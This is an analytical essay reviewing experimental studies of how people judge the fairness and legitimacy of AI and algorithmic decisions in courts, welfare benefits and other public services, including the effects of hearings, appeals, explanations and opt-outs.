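Offsetting is most plausible for decisions that humans now make from documents alone, such as small claims decided on paper. It is a poor argument for replacing a judge who already hears defendants in person, because the relevant gap there is the 0.65 points between a human judge and an AI judge who both hold a hearing.

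People probably do value a hearing before an AI judge, perhaps about half as much as one before a human. In Chen and colleagues' first study, a hearing before a human added 0.47 points and one before an AI added 0.13. In the second, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing helps an AI judge about as much as a human one. But a weighted average of the two studies leaves some doubt, because it puts the AI hearing about 0.17 points behind, right on the border of significance.

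Both figures may be too low, because about a fifth of the participants didn't correctly recall whether John had a hearing. The AI hearing was also primitive by current standards. An AI that asked John questions and responded to his answers might do better, as the voice agent did with job applicants in the Philippines.

### Do people want a human, or to be heard?

People seem to want both a hearing and a human judge. The human judge kept an advantage even when the AI judge also held a hearing, but a hearing before an AI still had some value.

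To find out why people preferred the human, Chen and colleagues asked participants four more questions about the judge and the hearing. They then estimated how much of the gap each answer could account for:

- how often the judge's decisions are correct (29%)
- whether the judge considered all the relevant facts (27%)
- whether the judge understood John's perspective (12%)
- whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments (2%)

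The first two fit the control account of procedural justice, in which people value a good process because it produces correct results. Chen and colleagues infer that an AI judge could close the gap as people learn how accurate it is. However, participants still preferred the human after reading that the algorithm predicted risks "to a very high degree of accuracy", so telling people that software is accurate evidently isn't enough to make them believe it.

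The 2% means only that differences in perceived voice explain very little of why people preferred human judges. A randomly assigned hearing clearly raised the ratings, so having a voice still matters.

These percentages are also less certain than the effects of the hearing, because the researchers did not randomly vary people's beliefs about accuracy or understanding. The analysis shows at most that dislike of AI judges goes along with doubts about their competence.

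Chen and colleagues warn that courts could abuse their findings. People might consider a court fair even if its long hearings never changed the algorithm's decisions, although in Fuller's view it would no longer be a court.

### Which part of the judge's work can AI do?

Nobody in these experiments assisted the robot judge. In practice, AI usually does part of the work, and people may find it more acceptable for some parts than for others. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, surveyed 269 people in Lithuania in 2021 about four stages of judging:

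- acquiring information, such as laws and similar cases
- analysing it
- selecting a decision
- implementing the decision, for example by writing and submitting the judgment

For each stage, respondents chose the level of automation they thought most likely to produce a fair verdict, from 1 (manual) to 5 (full). They accepted the most automation in acquiring information, where 40% chose the intermediate level. At that level, the computer gathers and filters material and highlights what is relevant. For each of the three later stages, only 17% to 21% chose the intermediate level, and the low level was the most popular. The average choice for these stages was about half a point lower than for acquiring information and did not differ significantly between them.

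At the implementation stage, "low" automation meant that the computer acts only after a human approves, and "intermediate" meant that the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Low automation resembles advisory control and intermediate automation resembles supervisory control, so the popularity of "low" suggests that people want the judge to approve before anything happens. Lawyers wanted even less automation at this stage than other respondents. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know more about what the work requires, or may be protecting their income.

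Quebec's guidelines make nearly the same distinction, letting AI find information but not reason about it. But software that only finds information can still harm the defendant. If it fails to highlight a case that would have helped them, the judge may never read it, much as a recruiter never sees the applicants whom an AI screen rejects. Barysė and Sarel suggest, as one explanation for the respondents' views, that they may have been thinking of ordinary search engines.

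The sample was not representative, and the levels of automation meant different things at different stages, since accepting an intermediate level of automation in searching concedes much less than accepting it in deciding. Respondents also chose what would produce the fairest verdict, so the results may not reflect a preference for a respectful procedure.

### Judges who use AI tools

*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) examined what people think of judges who use AI tools. The 1,800 American participants included roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people. Half read about a bail decision and half about sentencing. The judge either relied on their expertise alone, used both their expertise and an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool.

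Participants rated legitimacy and procedural justice from 1 to 5. They also picked words that fitted what they had read. Positive words such as "honesty" added a point, and negative ones such as "biased" took one away.

| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy | Procedural justice | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

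All the differences between neighbouring rows are statistically significant, but those for legitimacy are small. Using AI alongside expertise lowered the judge's legitimacy score by 0.08 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and relying on AI fully lowered it by 0.18.

The word scores suggest a much stronger reaction, with a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between the judge who used only expertise and the one who relied fully on AI. That is three times the gap in legitimacy scores, probably because most of the legitimacy scale was about judges in general, with statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial". Reading about one judge who relies fully on AI can greatly lower someone's opinion of that judge, but probably won't change their view of the whole profession.

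People were much more critical of judges who relied fully on AI than of judges who used it as one source among several, even though the judge formally makes the final decision in both cases. One participant found AI acceptable "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings". The Wisconsin court set a similar condition in *Loomis*. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach likewise found that people care how closely an official examines the case. In a real courtroom, though, the public rarely learns how much the judge relied on the software.

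Fine and colleagues also report that Black participants considered AI-assisted decisions fairer than other participants did, but their detailed results don't support this as a general claim. Black participants gave higher procedural justice ratings overall, including to judges who used no AI. For judges who combined AI with expertise, their ratings were about the same as everyone else's. They rated full reliance on AI higher than the other groups did in sentencing (3.49, against 3.09 for Hispanic and 3.21 for White participants), but lower than the others did in bail decisions.

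In a smaller experiment, Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated people, but viewed the hybrid decision much like the human one.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Fine and colleagues' finding. If Demir and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had 88 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not the 0.2 that Fine and colleagues found. An earlier bail study by Ric Simmons doesn't settle the question, because later authors disagree about its result. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that his 600 participants considered judges equally fair with or without a computer program, whereas Chen and colleagues say he found people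 sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms.

On balance, people seem to find a judge who consults AI but still does the thinking about as fair as one who works without it. There is no sign that AI makes the judge seem fairer, as software did for the human decision in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing case. People may already trust judges more than police officers, which would leave less for software to improve.

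### Would people accept a better algorithm?

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) measured how much better an algorithm would have to perform before people chose it over a human. In a conjoint experiment, about 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, with figures for each decision-maker's mistakes. Roughly half compared decision-makers who release defendants or hold them in jail before trial, and the rest compared ones who approve bank loans.

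In the court setting, these figures were the share of defendants who committed a crime after being mistakenly released, the share of White defendants wrongly jailed, and the share of minority defendants wrongly jailed. The difference between the last two measured unfairness.

When choosing between a human and an algorithm, people preferred the human by 7.6 percentage points in the court setting and 4.3 in the loan setting. In the court setting, they chose the human about 54% of the time. An algorithm with a crime rate 8 points lower than an otherwise identical human's would have been equally popular. Making the algorithm more equal between racial groups would not have been enough on its own to close the gap, even at the largest difference the experiment allowed.

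This preference is much weaker than the one among job seekers, for whom putting a human in charge was worth about 28 points. The experiments differ in many ways, including that job seekers could choose a human who used AI, while Bansak and Paulson offered only a human or an algorithm. But job seekers were also choosing a system that might one day judge them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing who should judge other people, and many probably saw themselves as possible victims of crime.

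A defendant facing months in jail before trial would probably weigh the figures differently, because the most important number for them is the chance of being wrongly held. Respondents also cared about wrongful jailing, though they risked nothing themselves by getting the balance wrong. Cutting the rate of wrongful jailing by one point for both White and minority defendants raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for cutting the crime rate by one point.

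Respondents also disagreed more than the average shows. In the court setting, about a third believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at keeping crime low in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% believed the same of humans and chose the human 63% of the time. Republicans preferred the human by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

Californians faced a similar choice in a 2020 referendum and rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Bansak and Paulson note that opponents had spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. The result doesn't fit well with the small weight their respondents gave to racial fairness. But voters were also deciding whether to keep cash bail and, unlike the respondents, had no table of error rates to compare.

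### Hardly anyone asked the defendants

Chen and colleagues, Fine and colleagues, and Bansak and Paulson all recruited from the general public. Voters have a legitimate say in how courts work, and some participants have surely been to court, but none was reacting to a binding decision in their own case.

Barysė and Sarel looked for people with court experience, and just over half of their respondents had some. Most of these had been witnesses, lawyers, victims or observers. Only 24 had been litigants and four had been criminal defendants, too few to say anything reliable about either group.

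People who have lost a case may care more about the hearing than onlookers do, or they may care only about the result. The surveys of litigants that support procedural justice theory covered human judges and arbitrators. AI-assisted arbitration would be a practical place to repeat those surveys, because the provider knows who the parties were, who won and what the software did.

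## What do people accept in benefits and other government decisions?

A tenant whose housing benefit stops can't claim it from another council. In that respect the tenant is more like a defendant than a job applicant, but a benefits office usually decides from forms and records, without a trial. The same software may also process thousands of claims, so one fault can affect thousands of households, many of which have no savings to live on while staff fix it.

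Officials also have discretion, the freedom to decide how a policy applies to a particular person. One official might excuse a tenant who sent a form late because they were in hospital, and another might not. Software could end that inconsistency, but it could also take away the tenant's only chance of being excused.

Governments mostly promote AI in welfare as a way to decide faster. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) quotes a report from Australia in which the welfare agency said it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, work that would normally have taken two and a half years. But welfare systems often look for fraud, and they can wrongly refuse people who qualify. Dong and colleagues warn that fear of a false accusation may also stop people from applying.

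### Claimants are less willing to let AI decide

Dong and colleagues ran three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the UK. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming welfare benefits, considered an application that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more false rejections. People rated their preference for each of 36 combinations of speed and error, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the second study, 1,462 British people made similar choices about Universal Credit, a benefit that about half of them were claiming. The normal wait in this study was four weeks.

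People were willing to give up some accuracy for speed. On average, saving a week made up for 2.4 percentage points more false rejections in the American study and 5 in the British one. The British look twice as tolerant of errors, but a week was an eighth (12.5%) of the American wait and a quarter of theirs. For each 1% cut in the wait, the two rates are almost the same:

US: 2.4 / 12.5 = 0.19

UK: 5 / 25 = 0.20

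The third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, also found an exchange rate of about 0.2. Its figures were clearer, starting from a wait of 40 working days and a false rejection rate of 30%. At that exchange rate, halving the wait would make up for a 10% increase in false rejections, from 30% to 33%.

These rates describe how people compare a faster AI with a more accurate one. They don't show how much faster or more accurate an AI would have to be before people chose it over a public servant. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, the British average was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant.

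In all 56 combinations across the first two studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The average gap was 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in the UK. That is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of British answers when the AI matched officials, so many claimants were more willing to let the AI decide than many non-claimants were.

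The third study counts against the obvious explanation, that claimants worry more about wrongful rejections. Claimants gave false rejections about 9% less weight than non-claimants, and speed about 51% less. The lower weight on speed is surprising because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Careless answers wouldn't explain this pattern, since they should have weakened both effects to a similar degree. Perhaps claimants doubt that the AI will be faster, or know that a wrongful rejection starts a longer wait. Dong and colleagues suggest only that claimants may care about other things, which non-claimants fail to recognise.

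One result from the first study hints at what those might be. The gap between the groups was widest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate than a public servant, which is when its error rate gave claimants the least reason to object. This fits the relational account of procedural justice, in which people may take being handed over to a program as a sign of low status. But the gap might also have narrowed for the worst programs because neither group wanted them, and the researchers didn't ask claimants about respect.

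The British study also tested one kind of hybrid decision by telling some participants that a claimant unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed this, but were not detectably more willing to let the AI decide. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the option to appeal made job seekers noticeably more likely to choose a hiring system. However, those job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, while each British participant saw only one arrangement, as a real claimant would.

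### Imagining a claim is a poor substitute for making one

Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants normally judged an application by someone else in their city, but these imagined applying themselves. In the UK, participants earned a small bonus for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

| Comparison | United States | United Kingdom |
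|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants' own answers, compared with claimants' | 5.9 points higher | 5.7 points higher |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

American non-claimants who imagined applying for benefits came no closer to claimants' answers than those who answered for themselves. In the UK, asking non-claimants to imagine a claimant's view and offering them a bonus narrowed the gap by only about a quarter. Non-claimants who had claimed another benefit, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at guessing claimants' answers.

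Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British figures support this, since the claimants' small error could be chance. The American figures are less convincing because both groups guessed badly and fewer than a hundred claimants were guessing. The evidence that non-claimants predict claimants poorly is stronger, as this result appeared in both countries.

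### What counts for more than a human

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) compared several things public agencies can change besides who decides, using a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK. Participants chose one system from each pair, first for deciding work visas and then for parking permits. For about half of them, the parking permits depended on where applicants lived, which left council staff little discretion, while for the rest they depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left staff a lot.

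The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that people would choose a system.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right in 99% of decisions, instead of 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Each application costs £10, instead of £100 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Appeal is possible | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Details of the algorithm are available on request | 3 | 5 | 3 |
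| Algorithm makes 25% of the decision, instead of all of it | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Algorithm makes 75% of the decision, instead of all of it | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy, cost and the chance to appeal all mattered more than human involvement. The size of these effects depends on the options the researchers offered, and raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts mistakes from 200 to 10 per 1,000 decisions. But even a rise from 80% to 90% added 8 points for visas, twice as much as having the human make most of the decision.

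The 4 points here are tiny compared with the roughly 28 points that a human was worth to job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The wording probably explains part of the difference. In every version that Horvath and colleagues offered, "an administrator processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so participants could not reject a system without any people in it. The percentages are also ambiguous. If software makes 75% of the decision on a housing benefit claim, an official might decide one claim in four or have a minor say in all of them, and a tenant could feel very differently about the two.

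The experiment tests whether people want a human to correct mistakes better than the hiring study does, because its accuracy figure described only the algorithm. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% changed the value of a mostly human decision by −2 points for visas, 0 for parking with little discretion and +4 for parking with much discretion. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. The estimates are too rough to rule out a modest effect, but like the hiring study, they give no sign that people want a human mainly to catch errors.

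Horvath and colleagues also conclude that people preferred to limit the human's share to 25% when staff had a lot of discretion, but the evidence is weak. The 4-point gain from a 25% share met only a lenient test of statistical significance, and its 3-point lead over a 75% share could be due to chance. When participants rated how fair each system was, the human's share made no detectable difference for either kind of parking permit. A preference for a small human share would make sense if people feared favouritism towards some applicants. However, Nagtegaal's public employees wanted a manager most for complex decisions, where discretion matters.

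Horvath and colleagues found that, at least for visas, the effect of human involvement also depended on whether participants preferred dealing with an administrator or using an app. Among those who preferred an administrator, support rose from 47% for systems in which the algorithm made the whole decision to 54% for those in which a human made most of it. The human's share did not affect support among people who liked using apps.

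### Decisions about everybody

People judge collective decisions, such as where to set a limit on housing benefit, partly by whether they had a say as citizens. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three studies of how much weight British respondents would give AI in public decisions. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these people rather than decide alone. They also found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. By that standard, people would be warier of letting software choose a new housing benefit limit than of letting it forecast what the limit would cost.

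Respondents thought that AI, much like experts, contributed more to good results (output legitimacy) than to public participation (input legitimacy) or the quality of the process (throughput legitimacy). Two German experiments tested whether adding AI to a collective decision changes these judgements.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), the more recent experiment, concerns where to put wind turbines. Its 1,205 participants read that either an AI or a citizens' council proposed sites, which a regional authority then had to approve. Two of the three researchers had earlier asked 572 members of a German online panel about the EU's annual budget. In that experiment, politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or politicians passed a budget that an AI had suggested.

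The table shows how ratings on five-point scales differed from those for the version without AI. Approval of the decision and the chance of reaching its goals are both parts of output legitimacy.

| What people rated | EU budget, AI alone | EU budget, AI suggests | Wind turbines, AI suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| A fair, satisfactory and appropriate process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
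| Chance of reaching the goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Approval of the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

All the differences for AI alone are statistically significant, but for the two hybrids only the loss of input legitimacy is significant. People accepted a hybrid's process and results about as readily as those of humans alone, but felt that citizens had less say. The budget was the same in every version, so people approved less of an identical result when AI alone had decided it.

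Politicians were a low baseline for input legitimacy in the budget experiment, averaging only 1.90 out of 5. The citizens' council was a higher baseline because it gave residents a form of participation that ordinary planning often lacks. Lünich and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 0.23-point gap as the effect of AI. The gap might have been smaller, or absent, if the AI had been compared with a normal planning office.

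The wind experiment found no other differences, but participants didn't see the two versions as very different. When asked how large a part technical applications played, they rated the AI version about 3.6 out of 5 and the citizens' council version about 3.2. If many of them thought the council relied on technology too, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

People's views on wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. Each extra point of support for wind power, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.88 points more approval of the decision. Telling people that the energy supply was a matter of national security made no detectable difference to how they judged either arrangement. However, the study took place in the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many participants probably already saw energy as a security issue.

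### Who is responsible when a decision discriminates?

A council might also hope that using software will reduce the blame it receives. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes research in which people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. They were also less inclined to blame the company, although they still thought less of it.

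Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. They held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

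Who wrote the software makes no difference to the tenant, because the council chose to use it and stopped the payments. But an agency that buys its software can apparently avoid some of the blame, which gives it a bad reason to outsource. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that this could leave gaps in accountability. The council and the contractor might each tell a tenant who complains that the other is responsible.

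Dutch citizens may be unusually alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, suggest that the country's childcare benefits scandal made officials more aware of both. If it had the same effect on the public, the results from Dutch citizens may not hold in countries without such a scandal.

People who receive a bad decision themselves may also react differently from people who judge the organisation. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people considered an unfavourable decision about themselves fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from AI than when it came from a human. This can be consistent with claimants' reluctance to let AI decide, because the claimants were saying in advance who should handle an application, while these people were reacting to a decision that had already gone against them.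 A tenant might want an official to decide the claim and still find a refusal less hurtful if it came from software.

### When taxpayers answer for claimants

Taxpayers are entitled to a view on how the state decides benefit claims because they pay for the system, they vote, and some will need it later. Their answers are good evidence of whether a government could introduce AI without losing public support, but weaker evidence of whether claimants would see the AI's decisions as legitimate.

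A representative sample doesn't solve this problem. If a fifth of respondents are claimants and they score the AI 5.9 points lower than everyone else, including them lowers the average by only

0.2 × 5.9 = 1.2 points

The published average would still be 4.7 points above what claimants said. A government that based its policy on that average could accurately say it had consulted the public, yet the policy could fail to reflect claimants' views.

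Asking taxpayers to imagine being claimants doesn't solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues found that it changed their answers little or not at all. People's difficulty in imagining being affected may also explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants wanted much the same procedures for themselves as for the general public.

The other studies have similar gaps. Horvath and colleagues asked UK residents to judge a visa system most of them would never need, though they might well need a parking permit. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home.

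Taxpayers' answers are still useful because claimants and non-claimants agreed on much. Both groups wanted fewer false rejections, valued speed to some degree, and lost trust in the government when it proposed an AI they disliked. Surveys of the general public can probably identify features that claimants also value, but they seem to overestimate how much claimants value speed and how willing claimants are to do without a public servant.

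A council can learn even less from these studies about how to divide the work between officials and software. In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 20 people discussed a prototype of an AI welfare service. Having humans in the loop and their own trust in government were among the things that reassured them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study of why people feel they lose control, describes an agency where layoffs leave the remaining staff barely able to correct the AI, which might have reassured them less. Dong and colleagues did ask claimants, but offered them only a public servant or an AI, with an appeal for some of the British participants. Their results don't show whether a council's tenants would accept an official who monitors the software instead of deciding each claim.

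## Do explanations, appeals and opt-outs matter more than a human decision-maker?

A tenant can't choose whether an official or software handles their housing benefit claim. When the decision letter arrives, they may care less about who made the decision than about whether the letter explains what went wrong and whether anyone will look at their payslip. The table shows what a council could offer, and whether each option would give the tenant process control (a say) or decision control (power over the result).

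| Measure | What the tenant can do | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Read why the benefit stopped | None by itself, but it shows which evidence would help | None |
| Appeal | Object and ask the council to reconsider | Yes, if the council accepts new evidence | None |
| Human re-review | Have an official decide the claim again | Only if the official accepts new evidence | None |
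| Opt-out | Ask for an official from the start | Only if the official listens | Over the procedure, but not the result |
| Outcome adjustment | Change part of the result, such as repaying over 24 months instead of 12 | None by itself | Some |

These measures overlap. An appeal may lead to a person reviewing the case, but a council could also run it through the same software again. An explanation doesn't provide recourse by itself, but a tenant who doesn't know that the council used an old income figure has no reason to send in a payslip.

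### An appeal or an occasional human check?

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, independently varied explanation, human oversight and the right to contest a decision. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applied for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The bank assessed the application with an algorithm and rejected it.

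Some participants saw how much each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result. Others saw only what Kim had told the bank. In about half of the versions, a bank employee checked decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the rejection, could object and add information for the same system to consider, or could ask a different human to decide again using the original information.

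Explanations raised informational fairness, people's sense that the bank had told Kim enough. Both kinds of appeal raised procedural fairness by similar amounts. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Participants who read about the employee rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased, but this result was exploratory and may be due to chance.

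The gain from appeals is partly built into the measure. One of the seven questions behind the procedural fairness score was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and appeals affected the answers to that question by far the most. Some of the gain therefore shows only that participants noticed the appeal.

They still didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new human decided. They rated Kim's influence over the outcome below −1 in every version. In their comments, 47 people asked for a way to discuss or negotiate the decision with a human, which a one-off written objection doesn't offer.

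The loan study was a weak test of human involvement. The employee looked only at cases where the algorithm was unsure, so they may never have looked at Kim's. The study also had only about 133 people on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a dissertation that includes the loan study, reports that human intervention did raise perceived fairness in the later experiment on holiday lets, where a civil servant evaluated each result. The loan study is therefore good evidence that people value an appeal more than an occasional check, but it provides little evidence about a human who decides every case.

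### Safeguards that changed little

Other researchers have found that an appeal makes no difference. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing against social media platforms' decisions to remove content, and none improved people's fairness ratings, as Yurrita and colleagues note. This may be because many people used their written appeals to object to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which an appeal against one decision can't change. The chance to appeal also made no detectable difference to Dong and colleagues' British respondents.

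Martin and Waldman compared several safeguards that organisations use or lawmakers have proposed. The table shows how each changed the legitimacy rating, on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with a notice that a computer program had made the decision. The cases in one survey did not mention an outcome, while those in the other described someone getting a good or bad result.

| Safeguard | No outcome given | Good or bad outcome |
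|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Annual independent audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| A professional oversees the automated decision | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Appeal was the only safeguard that scored more than a few points above a simple notice. But a notice is itself a safeguard. In the survey without outcomes, cases that mentioned an appeal averaged about 25 by a rough calculation, the same as cases in a separate survey that mentioned no safeguard. Perhaps reading about a safeguard also reminds people that something could go wrong.

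Appeals raised ratings far more when the outcome was bad. For bad outcomes, the average rating was −4.1 without a safeguard and 17.9 with an appeal. For good outcomes, it was 33.2 without a safeguard and 35.8 with an appeal. That makes sense, because an applicant who gets the job has nothing to appeal. These figures come from separate surveys with different respondents, so the 22-point difference is less reliable than a comparison within one survey.

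People still objected to decisions they thought rested on something improper, even when an appeal was available. When race was a factor, decisions averaged −24.6 even with a good outcome and an appeal. Similarly, an appeal might reassure a tenant whose income the council got wrong, but probably not one who learns that the software chose their file because of their ethnicity.

Martin and Waldman also ran one survey in which humans made the decisions. Those decisions received an average rating of −17.1, compared with −20.7 when a program decided the same kinds of case. Both averages were low because many of the cases used race or the day of the week as a factor. If the surveys are comparable, replacing the program with a human raised the average by less than 4 points, and removing the improper factors would have raised it far more.

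### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and three colleagues asked people to compare ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision to refuse a loan. The reviews differed in who carried them out, what they involved and how long they took. People wanted a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. But when they had to trade these off, the kind of review and its speed mattered more to them than who the reviewer was, according to a summary by Yurrita and colleagues.

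People thought a review was fairest when they could add new information, because it gave them a voice. In the loan experiment, people didn't rate this kind of review as fairer than a fresh decision by a human, perhaps because each participant saw only one kind of appeal and could not compare them. Similarly, a tenant may not notice that the form has no space for a payslip until they try to use it.

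Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer human reviewers because they want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and humans seem easier to influence than software. In their online study, people with a stronger general desire for control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly.

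This supports the control account of procedural justice, but people may want control for reasons other than correcting mistakes. A tenant whose claim the council rightly refused may still hope to persuade an official to change the decision. That could help explain why job seekers valued an appeal equally whether the AI made few mistakes or many. It also makes human review awkward for the council, because a reviewer who can be persuaded will treat tenants differently depending on how well they argue.

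### Reasons from an official or from software

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether giving good reasons for a decision could make up for the absence of a human. Its 4,250 participants in Germany matched the national population in age, gender and education. They saw decisions by public authorities about an asylum seeker who wanted to live nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who had applied for a master's course.

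For some participants, the decisions carried a human signature. For others, they had no signature and began with a statement that the process was fully automated. The letters gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. In the daycare case, the mother read:

- no reason
- an empty reason (the authority had followed the "applicable regulations")
- a general rule (places depend on the capacity of the centres she had chosen)
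- a specific reason (the general rule, and the fact that those centres were full)
- an alternative (the general rule, and the fact that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away)

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how fairly the authority had treated the person. The table shows how much each reason raised the average of these two ratings across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

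| Reason given | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining advantage of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Specific reason | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Giving specific reasons helped both kinds of decision, but it helped automated ones more, cutting the human's advantage by about two-thirds. In the university case, the remaining gap was less than 0.1 points and could easily be due to chance, but in the daycare case it was still about 0.3 points.

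The table can also show how an automated decision with a specific reason compares with a human decision that gives none:

1.21 − 0.58 = 0.63

The automated decision scores 0.63 points higher, so participants cared more about a good reason than about a human signature. Chen and colleagues found that hearings before an AI judge similarly offset the lack of a human. But an official can give reasons too, and a signed letter with a specific reason scored highest.

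Participants in this experiment learned very little about the human's role, because the signature didn't show whether the official had opened the file. An official who visibly examined the case might have had a larger advantage.

The effect of the empty reason is more worrying. Telling people that the authority followed the regulations gives them nothing to check or challenge, yet it raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.30 points. A council that cares only about its ratings could get some of the benefit of an explanation without giving people the reasons for its decisions.

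The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves. They point out that with some complex models, it is practically impossible to say which inputs produced a result. A council using such a model might send a tenant a specific, convincing reason that has little to do with why the software stopped the benefit, and the tenant would then collect evidence against the wrong reason.

### Letting people change the result

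An appeal leaves the decision with the organisation, whereas participants in a 2019 laboratory experiment could change the result themselves. The 71 participants, in 23 groups, used an algorithm from the website Spliddit to divide goods within each group. An interface explained how the algorithm had divided the goods, and each group could then discuss and adjust the result.

Explaining the result made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Being able to adjust the result made it seem fairer. People could correct for things the algorithm didn't know about, and the final division was partly their own work.

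Members of a group can see what each change costs the others. A benefits office can't easily copy this, because a tenant who could raise their own payment would be spending money that belongs to people outside the group. But it could let tenants adjust things that cost others little, such as the repayment schedule. Even this little control might matter to tenants, as it did to the people Dietvorst and colleagues studied.

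### When an opt-out isn't a real choice

An opt-out that lets people ask for a human may offer less choice than it appears to, though it seems to answer many of the objections to automation. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems can make people feel that they are making a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one. The risk is greatest for disadvantaged people, who have fewer people to advise them and are less able to recover from a mistake.

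Opt-outs from automated benefit decisions can raise a problem similar to the one Ji describes in careers and other life choices. Suppose the software decides a claim in two days and an official takes ten weeks. A tenant with savings can wait for the official, but one whose rent is due on Friday has to accept the software, whatever they think of it. The council could then report that 95% of tenants chose automation, even though some of them chose it only because they couldn't wait.

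People may not know about the alternative either, or it may not exist. Wang and colleagues point out that New York City's hiring law requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but its implementing rules don't require employers to provide one. The opt-out in their own experiment cost nothing, so job seekers would probably value a slow or costly one less.

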